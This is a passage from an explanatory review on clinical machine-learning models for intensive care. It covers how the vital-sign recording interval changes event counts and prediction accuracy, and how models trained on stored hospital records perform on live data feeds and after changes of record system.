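| 1 minute | 954,014 | 17,634 | 36.3 | 2,293 | 17.9 |
| 5 minutes | 190,926 | 12,044 | 35.5 | 1,573 | 16.2 |
| 15 minutes | 63,717 | 3,803 | 33.4 | 410 | 13.6 |
| 30 minutes | 31,893 | 1,814 | 31.4 | 154 | 11.6 |
| 1 hour | 15,962 | 820 | 28.5 | 65 | 9.8 |
| Nurses' charts | 29,167 | 3,471 | 37.3 | 1,587 | 30.5 |

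Between 5-second and 15-minute data, the number of low-pressure events fell by 72.7 percent. (For high pressure, the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 5-minute count as the 5-second one.)

The counts first rise because the event rule gets easier to satisfy when sampling is less frequent. A three-minute window holds 36 values at 5-second sampling, six at 30-second sampling and three at 1-minute sampling, and all of them must be below the limit. If a child's pressure is low for 2 minutes and 50 seconds and then recovers for 10 seconds, the last two values disqualify the window at 5-second sampling, but at 1-minute sampling all three medians are low, so the window counts.

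The rule also explains much of the later fall. When values are recorded every 5 minutes or less often, a window contains at most one value and many windows contain none, so the number of events falls with the number of values. If a child's pressure is low for a whole hour, the rule counts 20 events in 5-second data, 12 in 5-minute data and four in 15-minute data, although all three records show low pressure throughout. When the interval increased from 5 to 15 minutes, the number of values fell by 67 percent and the number of low-pressure events by 68 percent.

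Shah and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of brief episodes. The burden, which doesn't depend on counting windows, suggests that the loss is real but much smaller. When the recording interval increased from 5 seconds to 15 minutes, the burden fell by 9 percent for low pressure and 27 percent for high pressure. The larger fall for high pressure suggests that those episodes were shorter.

The burden of high pressure calculated from the nurses' charts was 63 percent higher than that from the 5-second data. Shah and colleagues suspect that staff chart more often while the pressure is abnormal. The calculation may also widen the gap, because it joins neighbouring values with straight lines. If a nurse charts 100 mmHg at 10:00 and 70 mmHg at 11:00, the line stays above a limit of 80 mmHg for 40 minutes, even if the real peak lasted only three minutes. The artefact filter could also have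 widened the gap, because it deleted sudden jumps lasting under five minutes from the monitor data, and some of those may have been real.

Shah and colleagues recommend recording vital signs at least every 5 minutes, and preferably continuously. They note that this is based on arterial pressure in one hospital's ECMO patients and that they have not tested it for other vital signs or other patients.

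### When the sparse record supplies the labels

To train a model that predicts low blood pressure, researchers need to know which patients had it. If they take this from the nurses' charts, they will label patients whose low blood pressure nobody charted as not having had it.

In Kim and Jin's data, the monitors showed new low blood pressure in 1,417 visits, and the charts recorded it in 364 of them. If a model correctly flagged all 1,417 visits and no others, scoring it against the charts would count 1,053 of its alarms as false and only 26 percent as correct. A model trained on the charted labels would learn an average risk of about 1.4 percent, when the real figure is 5.5 percent. It would also partly learn which patients nurses check, because only those patients can have a recorded event.

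Sparse data can also create events that did not happen. In *Accuracy of Quantifying Hypotension During Surgery Using Physiological Sensor Data*, Jacobsson, Valadkhani and colleagues (2026) analysed the pressure waveforms of 419 surgical patients. They defined an event as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Compared with the reference, which used the mean pressure of each heartbeat, keeping only one value every 15 seconds raised the number of events by 27.0 percent and their total length by 30.0 percent.

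The extra events appear when the record merges short dips into one. Suppose a patient's pressure falls below 65 mmHg twice, for 45 seconds each time, with 10 seconds above the limit in between. Neither dip counts as an event because each lasts less than a minute. But if no sample falls within those 10 seconds, the record shows one event of about 100 seconds. Jacobsson and colleagues tried to correct for the bias, for example by requiring an additional low value, but the corrections often did not reduce the errors.

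The beat-by-beat reference is strict, because a single heartbeat at 66 mmHg ends an event. In patients on a ventilator, each mechanical breath shifts the pressure by a few mmHg, so a pressure that hovers around 65 can produce a series of very short events. Some doctors would regard these as one long episode of low pressure, which is how they appear in the sparser data. The sampling interval is therefore part of the definition of the event. Two models for "hypotension" are not comparable if one was trained on labels from 15-second values and the other on labels from hourly charts.

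### Picking a value and averaging

The recording interval matters less for research questions that need only summary statistics. Salverda, Dekker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Descriptive Statistics for Retrospective Studies*, used recordings from 92 very premature babies in Leiden, the Netherlands. The hospital keeps second-by-second values for one year and minute-by-minute values for at least 15 years, so most older data are minute-by-minute. From the second-by-second data, the researchers kept only the value at the start of each minute.

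Keeping only the value from the first second of each minute barely changed the results. The average oxygen saturation was 94.96 percent in both versions, its standard deviation was 3.14 and 3.15, and the typical baby spent 0.36 and 0.35 percent of the time below 80 percent saturation. The selected values are a fair sample because a baby's condition is unrelated to when a minute begins, and there were about 19,000 of them per baby. In the 11 recordings shorter than 100 hours, the share of time below 80 percent differed more (0.60 and 0.75 percent), because such low values are rare. Minute data also can't show how long an episode lasted, since a single value of 78 percent could come from a dip of two seconds or of almost two minutes.

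Averaging, by contrast, can produce a value the patient never had. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg for 49 minutes of an hour and 50 mmHg for 10 minutes, and the monitor shows 290 mmHg for the remaining minute while a nurse flushes the arterial line. The hourly average is about 74 mmHg.

| Summary of the hour | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 74 mmHg |
| Median | 75 mmHg |
| One reading on the hour | 75 mmHg in 49 of 60 cases |
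| Lowest value | 50 mmHg |
| Highest value | 290 mmHg |
| Time below 65 mmHg | 10 minutes |

The mean looks normal because the flush artefact cancels most of the effect of the real drop. Without the artefact, the mean would be 71 mmHg. The median shows neither the artefact nor the ten minutes of dangerously low pressure. The lowest value and the time below 65 mmHg capture the drop, but they would also have captured a false zero. Programs that compute these summaries need to remove artefacts first.

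### Do denser inputs improve predictions?

Four recent studies trained models on denser and sparser versions of the input data. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) predicted dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen saturation within three hours. *Engineering biomarker representations of vital signs data enhances deep learning mortality prediction* (Mamandipoor, Shen and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in hospital after the first day in intensive care. *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* (Stein, Carter and colleagues, 2025) predicted worsening circulation in children within 12 hours. *Predicting respiratory decompensation in mechanically ventilated adult ICU patients* (Tan, Young and colleagues, 2023) predicted, one hour ahead, when ventilated patients would start to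 need more support from the ventilator.

| Study | AUROC with denser inputs | AUROC with sparser inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.83 (1 second) | 0.82 (1 minute) |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues, HiRID | 0.703 (5 minutes) | 0.680 (hourly means) |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues, eICU | 0.746 (5 minutes) | 0.736 (hourly means) |
| Stein and colleagues | 0.949 (exact charting times) | 0.935 (15 minutes), 0.921 (1 hour) |
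| Tan and colleagues | 0.826 (5-minute medians from monitors) | 0.737 (nurses' charts) |

Models given more frequent readings did better every time, but mostly by a small margin. Wang and colleagues trained their model on 1,702 patients in Guangzhou, China, and the table gives its results on 4,177 patients from MIMIC-III. They also tested hourly data and describe the overall decline as marked, but their example is a drop in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.82, which is statistically significant but has little practical importance. Adding laboratory results and demographic data made three times as much difference, raising the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86. Mindray, which employs at least one of the authors, made the monitors used in Guangzhou and would benefit if hospitals wanted second-by-second data.

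The same study shows that trends matter, because the AUROC fell to 0.80 without the features that describe them. The program calculated other features, such as the variance, over the preceding 15 minutes, which contain 900 values at 1-second sampling and 15 at 1-minute sampling. Hourly data provide at most one value, which is too few to calculate a variance. Minute data may therefore be dense enough for most of this model's features, but hourly data are not.

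Mamandipoor and colleagues found that the way a program summarises the data matters more than the interval. Their third version of the inputs had one row per hour, like the hourly means, but each row described the previous three hours of 5-minute data, including the extremes, the variability, the number of abnormal episodes and the time spent beyond set limits. This version reached an AUROC of 0.852 on HiRID and 0.836 on eICU, a gain of 0.09 to 0.15 over the raw 5-minute values. The network that received raw values had to learn such patterns from 288 time steps per vital sign, and it evidently did not.

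None of these versions was ready for clinical use. The best Brier score on HiRID was 0.190, worse than the 0.073 a model would have scored by giving every patient the average risk of 7.9 percent. The researchers had shown the network deaths and survivals about equally often during training, which makes the predicted risks far too high.

In the PicEWS study, the AUROC understates how much performance drops with less frequent data, because only about 6 percent of the test samples came before a deterioration. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.552 to 0.442 with 15-minute data and 0.397 with hourly data. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of deteriorations, the full model gave about 1.7 false alarms per true alarm, and the hourly model gave about 2.9.

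However, the full PicEWS model did not use minute data from monitors. The charts contained a systolic pressure only about 1.5 times an hour. A program placed each reading at its exact minute and filled gaps of up to 90 minutes by linear interpolation. If it interpolated before dividing the data into windows, as the description suggests, the last minutes before a prediction could contain information from a reading not yet taken. That would favour the version with exact times. Stein and colleagues also did not retune the model's settings for the sparser data, which could have put the sparser versions at a further disadvantage.

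Some of the loss may come from removing information about how often staff took each reading, rather than from removing physiological detail. When the researchers left out this information, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.552 to 0.488. Resampling to one value per hour also removes much of it.

Tan and colleagues found the largest gap, but it is also the hardest to interpret. All the models in the table used the same 464 patients, but the researchers selected the monitor model's 167 inputs from 12,853 candidates. With so many candidates and so few patients, some inputs will predict the outcome by chance. The result is reliable only if the researchers repeated the selection in each round without that round's test patients, and they do not describe doing so. A model trained on the charts of 1,921 patients reached 0.792, so having more patients also helped.

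### When a model trained on hourly charts receives minute data

A hospital may train a model on nurses' hourly charts, because those are the records in its archive, and then connect the model to monitors that send a value every minute. The model's predictions can then be wrong even if every value is correct.

Changing how often vital signs are recorded affects the extremes first. Suppose a stable patient's mean arterial pressure fluctuates randomly around 80 mmHg with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. If the readings are independent, the lowest of 24 hourly readings will be about 64 mmHg on average, and the lowest of 1,440 minute readings about 53 mmHg. The difference would be smaller in practice because neighbouring readings resemble each other. A model that has learned to treat a daily low of 53 mmHg as a sign of shock will overestimate this patient's risk if it is given the minute readings.

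More readings also bring more artefacts. O'Halloran and colleagues found probable errors in 0.85 percent of the blood pressures in the eICU monitor data. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a day would be 19 percent with 24 readings and 91 percent with 288, which is one every 5 minutes. Errors occur in clusters, so the second figure is too high, but the chance still rises with more readings. A single gross error can set the day's highest or lowest value, and no nurse has confirmed the readings.

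A model that uses the number of readings as an input will receive values that did not appear in its training data. Such inputs can be predictive on their own. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a model given only how often staff had measured each variable and how much data was missing predicted death with an AUROC of 0.76. It is hard to predict whether the error will raise or lower the predicted risk. Frequent readings often mean that staff are worried, but in the PicEWS model, frequent blood pressure readings were associated with a lower predicted risk.

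For models that process a sequence of values, sampling frequency also changes how much time the sequence covers. The last 24 values span a day in hourly training data but only 24 minutes in live data recorded every minute. A rise in heart rate of 10 beats per minute between two values is slow in hourly data and sudden in minute data. *FlowState* (2025) shows this kind of failure outside medicine. It tested forecasting models at intervals from 15 to 135 minutes, and some did well only at common intervals such as 15, 30 and 60 minutes, which they had probably seen in training.

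Reducing the live data to one value per hour brings it closer to the data the model was trained on. A single reading is a better choice than an hourly average, because the model learned from single readings. Hourly readings still differ from nurses' charts, because nurses decide when to chart and whether to accept the value on the screen. In the children studied by Shah and colleagues, the burden of high blood pressure was three times as large in the nurses' charts as in regular hourly data from the same arterial lines.

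Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested the opposite mismatch, in which a model trained on full records receives sparser ones. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. One used the latest values and the trends in each measurement, and a larger one also used the timing and frequency of the readings. Pike compared them by log loss, for which lower is better. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who dies adds 2.3 to the total if the predicted risk was 10 percent, and 0.7 if it was 50 percent.

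In eICU, timing information lowered the log loss by 0.004 when the records were complete. The benefit disappeared when Pike randomly deleted half of the readings. The model with timing information did worse than the one without it by 0.005 when he deleted three quarters of the readings, and by 0.018 when he removed the last 12 hours. After he retrained both models on records thinned to half or a quarter, timing information again lowered the log loss, by about 0.004 in each case. So the harm came mainly from the mismatch between training and test records, and less from the loss of data. The retrained models did worse on complete records, where the log loss of the model with timing information rose by 0.004 after training on half of the readings and by 0.018 after training on a quarter.

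Pike also kept the number of readings constant and changed only their timing. With about a quarter of the readings left, spreading them evenly over the 48 hours gave better predictions than choosing them at random. Even spacing improved log loss by 0.043 for a model with timing information and by 0.007 for one without it. A change to a hospital's charting schedule can therefore affect a model's accuracy even if nurses take as many readings as before. Real changes may have different effects from Pike's simulations, because staff would probably reduce readings first for their most stable patients.

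### The interval depends on the outcome and the warning time

Hourly data may be enough for slow outcomes. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) found that going from daily to hourly data only slightly improved predictions about antibiotic treatment, which usually changes over days. Circulatory failure is faster, but the 45,886 events in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), which used HiRID data in 5-minute steps, lasted 320 minutes on average. Hourly readings would rarely miss an event of that length, but they could detect it up to an hour late.

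That delay matters most when the warning time is short. With regular readings, a change in the patient reaches the model after half an interval on average, which is 30 minutes for hourly readings and 30 seconds for readings taken every minute. The random forest that Wang and colleagues trained on 1-second data gave its first correct warning a median of 30 minutes before the event. The average delay from hourly readings would use up about all of that time. For PicEWS's 12-hour predictions, half an hour is about 4 percent of the window, so the delay alone does little harm.

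For events that develop within minutes, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, the evidence supports recording vital signs about once a minute. There is little reason to store a reading every second, which raised AUROC by 0.01 in Wang and colleagues' study. However, a model that analyses the shape of the pressure wave would need far more detailed recordings.

Denser recording also does not prevent accuracy from falling as the prediction window lengthens. When Wang and colleagues extended the window from one hour to five, the AUROC on MIMIC-III fell from 0.84 to 0.81 and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 73 to 54 percent, although the model still had a value for every second.

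## Does a model built on stored records keep its accuracy on live data?

Researchers test most prediction models on stored records, which a hospital copies into a research database some time after staff enter them. On the ward, the model receives a live feed. The stored and live data can differ for the same patient on the same day, even if the hospital, the sensors and the sampling interval are the same.

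In the live systems Albu and colleagues describe, an event such as a new laboratory result, or a timer that runs every 24 hours, triggers a request for a prediction. The record system sends the patient's data, generally in the FHIR format, to a separate program. The program prepares the data, runs the model and returns a prediction, which staff see as an alert or a flag in the patient's chart. Ideally, the program extracts and prepares the data exactly as the researchers did for training. Often it can't use the same source, because data reach the research database hours or days late and after several rounds of processing. Programmers then have to write a second set of queries for the record system, which may return different values from the first.

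### One morning in two versions

The table shows an invented patient whose risk a model estimates at noon. It compares the data the model would receive live with the stored record of that morning as it stands a month later.

| Item | Live feed at 12:00 | Stored record a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at 08:00 | No value, because the nurse types it in at 13:10 | 88/50 mmHg, filed under 08:00 |
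| Temperature at 09:00 | 73.2 °C, a typing error | 37.2 °C, corrected that afternoon |
| Antibiotic | Ordered for seven days | Stopped after one dose |
| Ward | Code "5B" | Code "SURG-5" |
| Diagnosis | None yet | Pneumonia, coded after discharge |

Researchers can detect a late, backdated blood pressure entry if the database also stores the time of entry, but they cannot detect a corrected temperature if it keeps only the final version. Even records that no researcher has cleaned can contain corrections that staff made during the patient's care. A model trained on these records has learned from data with fewer typing errors than the data it will receive on the ward.

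The ward code differs between stored and live data because two programs translated the same location in different ways. The model treats an unfamiliar code as either a new ward or no ward. If a feed fails altogether, the stored record may not show it, because the missing data can still arrive after the connection is restored.

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that stores, for each entry, both the time of the event and the time the information became available. In a public sample of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, the information became available after the event in 71 percent of the entries with a time. One patient's thyroid result arrived eight hours after the blood draw. Another patient's lung fluid sample has an availability time almost 61 days after it was taken, but that may be the time of a final amendment rather than the first report.

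Many databases do not record when each entry became available, so the software has to assume that it was available immediately. It made this assumption for 11 percent of timed entries in the full MIMIC-IV data and for nearly all of them in a dataset from the University of Colorado. Researchers cannot reconstruct the live feed from stored records like Colorado's.

### What backdated diagnoses do to a test score

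Yang and colleagues also measured how much such entries can distort a model. They used 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who stayed in hospital for at least three days, 3.2 percent of whom died during the stay or within about a day of discharge. A logistic regression predicted these deaths from counts of the codes in each record. In one version, the researchers included only entries available at the time of prediction. In another, they moved all diagnoses from the current stay to the time of admission. Programs that convert hospital data can easily make the same change by mistake, because the diagnosis table often has no timestamps.

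These are the AUROCs for predictions made six hours after admission:

| Diagnoses in the training data | Diagnoses in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only those available at the time | Only those available at the time | 0.829 |
| Backdated to admission | Backdated to admission | 0.965 |
| Backdated to admission | Only those available at the time | 0.642 |

The model's score would fall from 0.965 to 0.642 in live use. That is about 0.19 below the score of a model trained on the correct times, because the model learned to rely on diagnoses that are not yet in the record after six hours and gave the other inputs too little weight. The area under the precision-recall curve fell even further, from 0.654 to 0.071, where chance would give 0.032.

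Late laboratory results mattered much less. A model trained on all entries whose event time had passed, including results not yet available, came within 0.012 of the correct model when both received only available data. The damage therefore depends on which entries have the wrong time. A potassium result that appears an hour early in the training data reveals little, but a diagnosis from the end of the stay can reveal the outcome.

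The experiment imitates a live feed with stored records, so it covers late entries but not later corrections, changed codes or failed connections. Researchers have to run the model in a hospital to include those.

### An infection model tested on three versions of the data

The model in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) estimates every day whether a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital, which has more than 1,000 beds, will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotic treatment. They trained a logistic regression on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 included an infection. A program turned each record into 8,070 yes-or-no inputs and sorted numerical values into fifths. Ötles and colleagues do not describe correcting any values by hand.

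The training data came from the hospital's research database, where entries appeared one day to one week after staff made them, too late for daily predictions. For live use, the team built special tables for drugs, vital signs and patient locations, with a delay of less than eight hours. The model ran on these tables from July 2020 to June 2021 in a silent deployment, meaning that only the researchers could see the risk scores.

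Comparing the live year with the previous year's stored data would mix changes in the patients and the hospital's routines with the change in data source. To separate them, Ötles and colleagues waited until the live year was over and then extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database.

| Data | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, stored | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
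| 2020–21, stored | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same source in different years, and the last two use the same patients with different sources. The total loss in AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

total gap = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

change of year = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

change of data source = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The two parts add up to the total (−0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011). The model ranked patients slightly better in the new year than in the old one, and the live feed worsened its ranking by more than the total gap suggests.

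The Brier score, where lower is better, shows the reverse pattern. It worsened by 0.023 with the change of year and by only 0.003 with the change of source. These scores are hard to interpret, though. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, but fewer than 1 percent of the patients became infected, so a model that gave everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.007. The model's score of 0.163 means that the highest predicted risk during a stay was typically around 40 percent for patients who never became infected. Its output can rank patients but is not a usable probability. The worse Brier score in the second year mostly reflects a small further rise in these inflated predictions.

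### How certain the Michigan result is

Only 157 patients in the first year and 188 in the second became infected, so chance has a large influence on the AUROC. The 95 percent interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the live model could have been somewhat better than the stored result suggested, or clearly worse. The loss from the change of data source was not statistically significant either, but it was hard to detect because the researchers resampled the stored and live data separately, although both contained the same patients. Resampling each patient's stored and live data together would probably have given a narrower interval.

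The finding that the change of year did not reduce accuracy may also be specific to that year, which fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital opened new wards and tightened its infection control. The researchers suspect that this prevented more of the infections that patients catch in hospital than of those they bring with them, which are easier to predict. Without the pandemic, accuracy could have fallen.

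The stored data may still change. Some records had been in the database for more than two years and others for only weeks. Most changes happen within 30 days of discharge, so Ötles and colleagues expect later changes to have little effect on the result. If this is wrong, repeating the analysis could reveal a larger gap.

### Which inputs differed

For 6,178 of the 8,070 inputs (77 percent), the live and stored versions differed on at least one day for at least one patient. This count includes inputs with a single mismatch among tens of thousands of patient-days, and only 20 percent of all inputs differed on more than 1 percent of the days. Each patient's highest risk scores on live and stored data had a correlation of 0.9. The two scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 stays, and in 41 of those the live system produced no output on many days.

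The model failed to run on ten of 356 days. Between mid-December and February, a fault in the feed that reports admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data, and the model couldn't run. No test on stored data could have predicted these failures, and the AUROC doesn't count a missing prediction as an error, even though a patient whose risk rises on such a day gets no warning.

To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with its stored version and left the rest alone. They did this for the period up to 21 December 2020, when the AUROC on live data was 0.769.

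| Inputs replaced with their stored version | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Location in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The drug history mattered most. For the live version, the program had to combine the research database, which was up to a week behind, with new tables covering the missing days. It also had to identify which of a patient's earlier visits counted as hospital stays, using a code that staff can change later.

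Using the stored versions of the vital signs and laboratory results did not improve the predictions. Staff had had time to correct these values, but the corrections were either rare or irrelevant to this model. The result doesn't extend to every model, because vital signs supplied only 17 of the 8,070 inputs here and sorting values into fifths hides small corrections. The patients were also on ordinary wards as well as in intensive care, so most vital signs probably came from nurses' charts and not directly from monitors.

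Some of the problems are easy to fix. The location codes differed because the two programs translated the same information differently, so both can use the same code in future. Problems caused by how staff work are harder to fix. Planned start and end dates of drugs change with the treatment, and the flag for an abnormal laboratory result can appear up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues therefore replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses had given. Orders are available earlier, but doctors often cancel or change them. Ötles and colleagues also suggest that hospitals keep a history of what the database contained at each moment, so that researchers can train models on the data as they were at the time.

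### What silent deployment can show

In a silent deployment, the model makes each prediction before the outcome is known, using only the data that have arrived by then. Ward staff don't see the predictions, so the model cannot change the outcomes that researchers later use to score it. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) add in *DEPLOYR* that a silent deployment can reveal a badly chosen test group. If researchers excluded patients because of something that happened after the prediction, the live model will make predictions for the kinds of patients who were missing from its test. But a silent deployment cannot show whether the model's warnings would help anyone, because nobody acts on them.

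Corbin and colleagues silently deployed twelve random forests at Stanford to predict, when a doctor ordered a blood test, whether the result would be abnormal. The inputs were the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, drug orders and earlier laboratory results. A program turned them into counts and sorted numerical values into fifths. The training data came from Stanford's research database and covered 2015 to 2021. The live data came directly from the record system's database between 11 January and 15 February 2023.

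All twelve models did worse live. The AUROC fell by between 0.01 for calcium and 0.08 for sodium, and the average fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The average loss of about 0.05 is three times what the change of data source cost in Michigan, but it also includes the effects of time and of different patients. The mean age of patients with a magnesium test, for example, was 53 in the stored data and 62 in the live data. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes:

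- Patients and practice may have changed since the training period.
- Some data that appear in the research database may not have been available when the doctor ordered the test.
- The translation between the two sources may have been imperfect.

They did not extract the live weeks again from the research database, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### When a more complete form exists only in the archive

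The clearest example of missing live data comes from three hospital sites in London. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, predicted which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery, then added up the individual risks to forecast the number of beds needed. They used data on 38,656 operations from 2019 to 2023 and set rules for handling missing and impossible values. One model used 31 routine inputs, such as laboratory results, vital signs and planned operation length. A larger model used 38 inputs, some from the forms staff fill in when they book and assess patients before surgery.

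In the stored data, 85 to 95 percent of these forms were complete. In a three-week silent deployment in 2024, using data that the hospital updated once a day, 45 to 55 percent were complete, evidently because staff filled in many of them later. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90 to 95 percent complete in both datasets.

The next table shows the root mean square error, in beds per day, of forecasts for the largest site made one day before surgery. This measure counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The last row shows the hospital's existing method, which counts the patients for whom staff have requested an intensive care bed.

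| Forecast | Stored data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 31 routine inputs | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Model with 38 inputs, including forms | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Beds requested by staff | 0.96 | 1.64 |

The order is exactly reversed. Anyone looking only at the stored data would have kept the existing method or chosen the larger model. The same reversal occurred at one of the other two sites, while at the third the staff's requests gave the best forecast in both versions of the data. The AUROC for individual patients showed little of this, falling from 0.91 to 0.88 for the smaller model and from 0.92 to 0.88 for the larger one.

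The live test included only 710 operations and 81 admissions to intensive care, so the differences between the forecasts are uncertain. The difference in how complete the forms were is too large to be due to chance, and it would affect any model that uses the forms.

### Models that lost almost nothing

Other models did about as well live as on stored data. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) tested models for delirium (acute confusion), sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals. An automatic program prepared the data and trained a separate set of neural networks for each hospital on its own records, some dating back to 2004. The inputs were laboratory results, earlier diagnoses and medical terms that software extracted from doctors' notes. In the first half of 2021, the record system sent a patient's data to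 the models whenever something relevant happened, such as a new laboratory result arriving.

At the end of the day of admission, the average AUROC was 0.830 on stored data and 0.831 live. At discharge it was 0.948 on stored data and 0.942 live. The delirium model at one hospital fell from 0.853 on stored data to 0.809 live on the day of admission, while the sepsis models did slightly better live on average. By comparison, the average AUROC at discharge fell by 0.08 when Sun applied the models to data from one of the other hospitals.

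The gap may be small because the program also trained the models on shortened versions of each record, so they learned to make predictions from incomplete data. This is a practical remedy for late entries, provided the data missing from the shortened records resemble the data missing from the live feed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The figures at discharge are high partly because the model has data from the whole stay by then, but a warning that late is not much use. Staff also saw the alerts during the deployment, and the outcome was the diagnosis code that the hospital assigned at discharge. If an alert prompted a doctor to look for delirium and record it, the model helped to produce the code that confirmed its prediction, which would make it look more accurate on live data than it was.

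*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) used the Stanford software again for a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. The AUROC was 0.76 on stored data and 0.77 live, although the distributions of some inputs had shifted and an update to the record system had renamed some drugs. The 95 percent interval for the live result was 0.66 to 0.87, so the study could easily have missed a loss as large as the average for Stanford's twelve earlier models.

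City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, has run a model for predicting death within 90 days on two kinds of data feed. The developers trained it on data from 28,484 patients and filled gaps only in obvious cases, because the model's boosted trees can handle missing values. In a silent pilot during 2020, the model received data once a day from the hospital's data warehouse and reached an AUROC of 0.86. In 2021 it received a continuous stream of messages from the record system and reached 0.85, so the faster feed reduced accuracy little, if at all. The original test on stored data gave 0.82, but that result is not directly comparable because the developers retrained the model after that test, which also excluded visits in the last seven days of life, when death is probably easiest to predict.

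Two more recent studies had similar results. At Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, a random forest sorted heart patients into short and long stays. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.776 over six months of silent deployment, consistent with the test on stored data. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026), the AUROC of a model predicting death after surgery fell significantly but only modestly in live use. However, the researchers had trained the model on both inpatients and outpatients and tested it live on inpatients alone.

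### Does any of this test uncleaned training data?

These studies test a change of data source, and often a change of year and patients too. None of them compared a model trained on cleaned records with one trained on uncleaned records by running both on the same live feed, so their evidence on uncleaned data is indirect.

The Michigan, Stanford and German models learned from records that software had prepared, and they still ranked patients usefully on live data. When researchers could explain a loss of accuracy, the cause was missing forms, late entries, inconsistent codes or failed feeds. None of them traced a loss to artefacts or typing errors, but only the Michigan team checked the measured values separately, and their model hardly depended on vital signs.

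There is even less evidence for bedside monitor data, where artefacts are most common. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a silent deployment in a children's intensive care unit. With a threshold that produced as many alerts as the unit's existing warning tool, the model detected 61 percent of critical deteriorations, compared with 39 percent for the tool. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, it detected eight of ten cardiac arrests, although only about 4 percent of its alerts were correct. These results show that a model can be useful on a live intensive care feed, but not how much accuracy it lost between stored and live data, or whether artefacts caused any of the false alarms.

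Doctors' notes may be unfinished or missing when a live model needs them. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) gives this as a reason for testing a sepsis model silently on hourly data from two emergency departments. Cleaning the stored notes would not help, because the live model would still lack the text.

Hospitals already use models whose developers may have done little cleaning. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (2025) reviewed warning systems in use and found that half of them either did not handle data errors or did not report doing so. Most of the others removed values outside a plausible range. Extensive cleaning is therefore not a condition for putting a model into use, but a model in use is not necessarily accurate.

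Deasy and colleagues tested their model, which accepts every type of entry, only on stored records. Its tolerance of wrong values would not help in live use when some values have not yet arrived.

A hospital could test the effect of cleaning during a silent deployment. It would train two versions of a model on the same patients, one with hand-corrected values and one without, and log both versions' predictions on the same live feed. It could then extract data for the same period again from the research database, as the Michigan team did, to measure how much of each version's loss of accuracy came from the feed and how much from the cleaning.

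## What happens when the recording system, the device or the hospital changes?

In most of the live tests described so far, a model ran for weeks or months in the hospital that had supplied its training data, with the same record software and sensors. Hospitals eventually replace both. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, notes that more and more hospitals are switching to record systems from other vendors. The conversion can corrupt data or mismatch patient records, and two systems may have different names for the same kind of anaemia. A model's inputs can therefore change even if the patients and their illnesses stay the same.

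### One hospital, two record systems

In 2008, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. Nurses still measured heart rate, but its code in the database changed from 211 to 220045. The codes for the other vital signs and laboratory tests changed too, so the old and new records had no codes in common.

Users of the public MIMIC-III data can easily overlook the change of recording system, because the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount. Researchers usually split the patients at random, so the model trains on records from both systems. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real year of each stay under a special agreement, which let them train models on earlier years and test them on later ones, as a hospital would have to.

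The models used data from the first 24 hours of each ICU stay to predict whether the patient would die in the ICU. For each hour and each of 181 laboratory and vital-sign fields, they received the latest value, whether staff had taken a measurement that hour, and the time since the last measurement. This gave about 13,000 inputs per patient. For each test year from 2003 onwards, the researchers retrained the models on all earlier years.

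They did this once with the raw fields and once after grouping fields that measure the same thing. The largest drop is the AUROC in the first test year minus the AUROC in the worst later year.

| Model | Raw fields: average AUROC | Raw fields: largest drop | Grouped: average AUROC | Grouped: largest drop |
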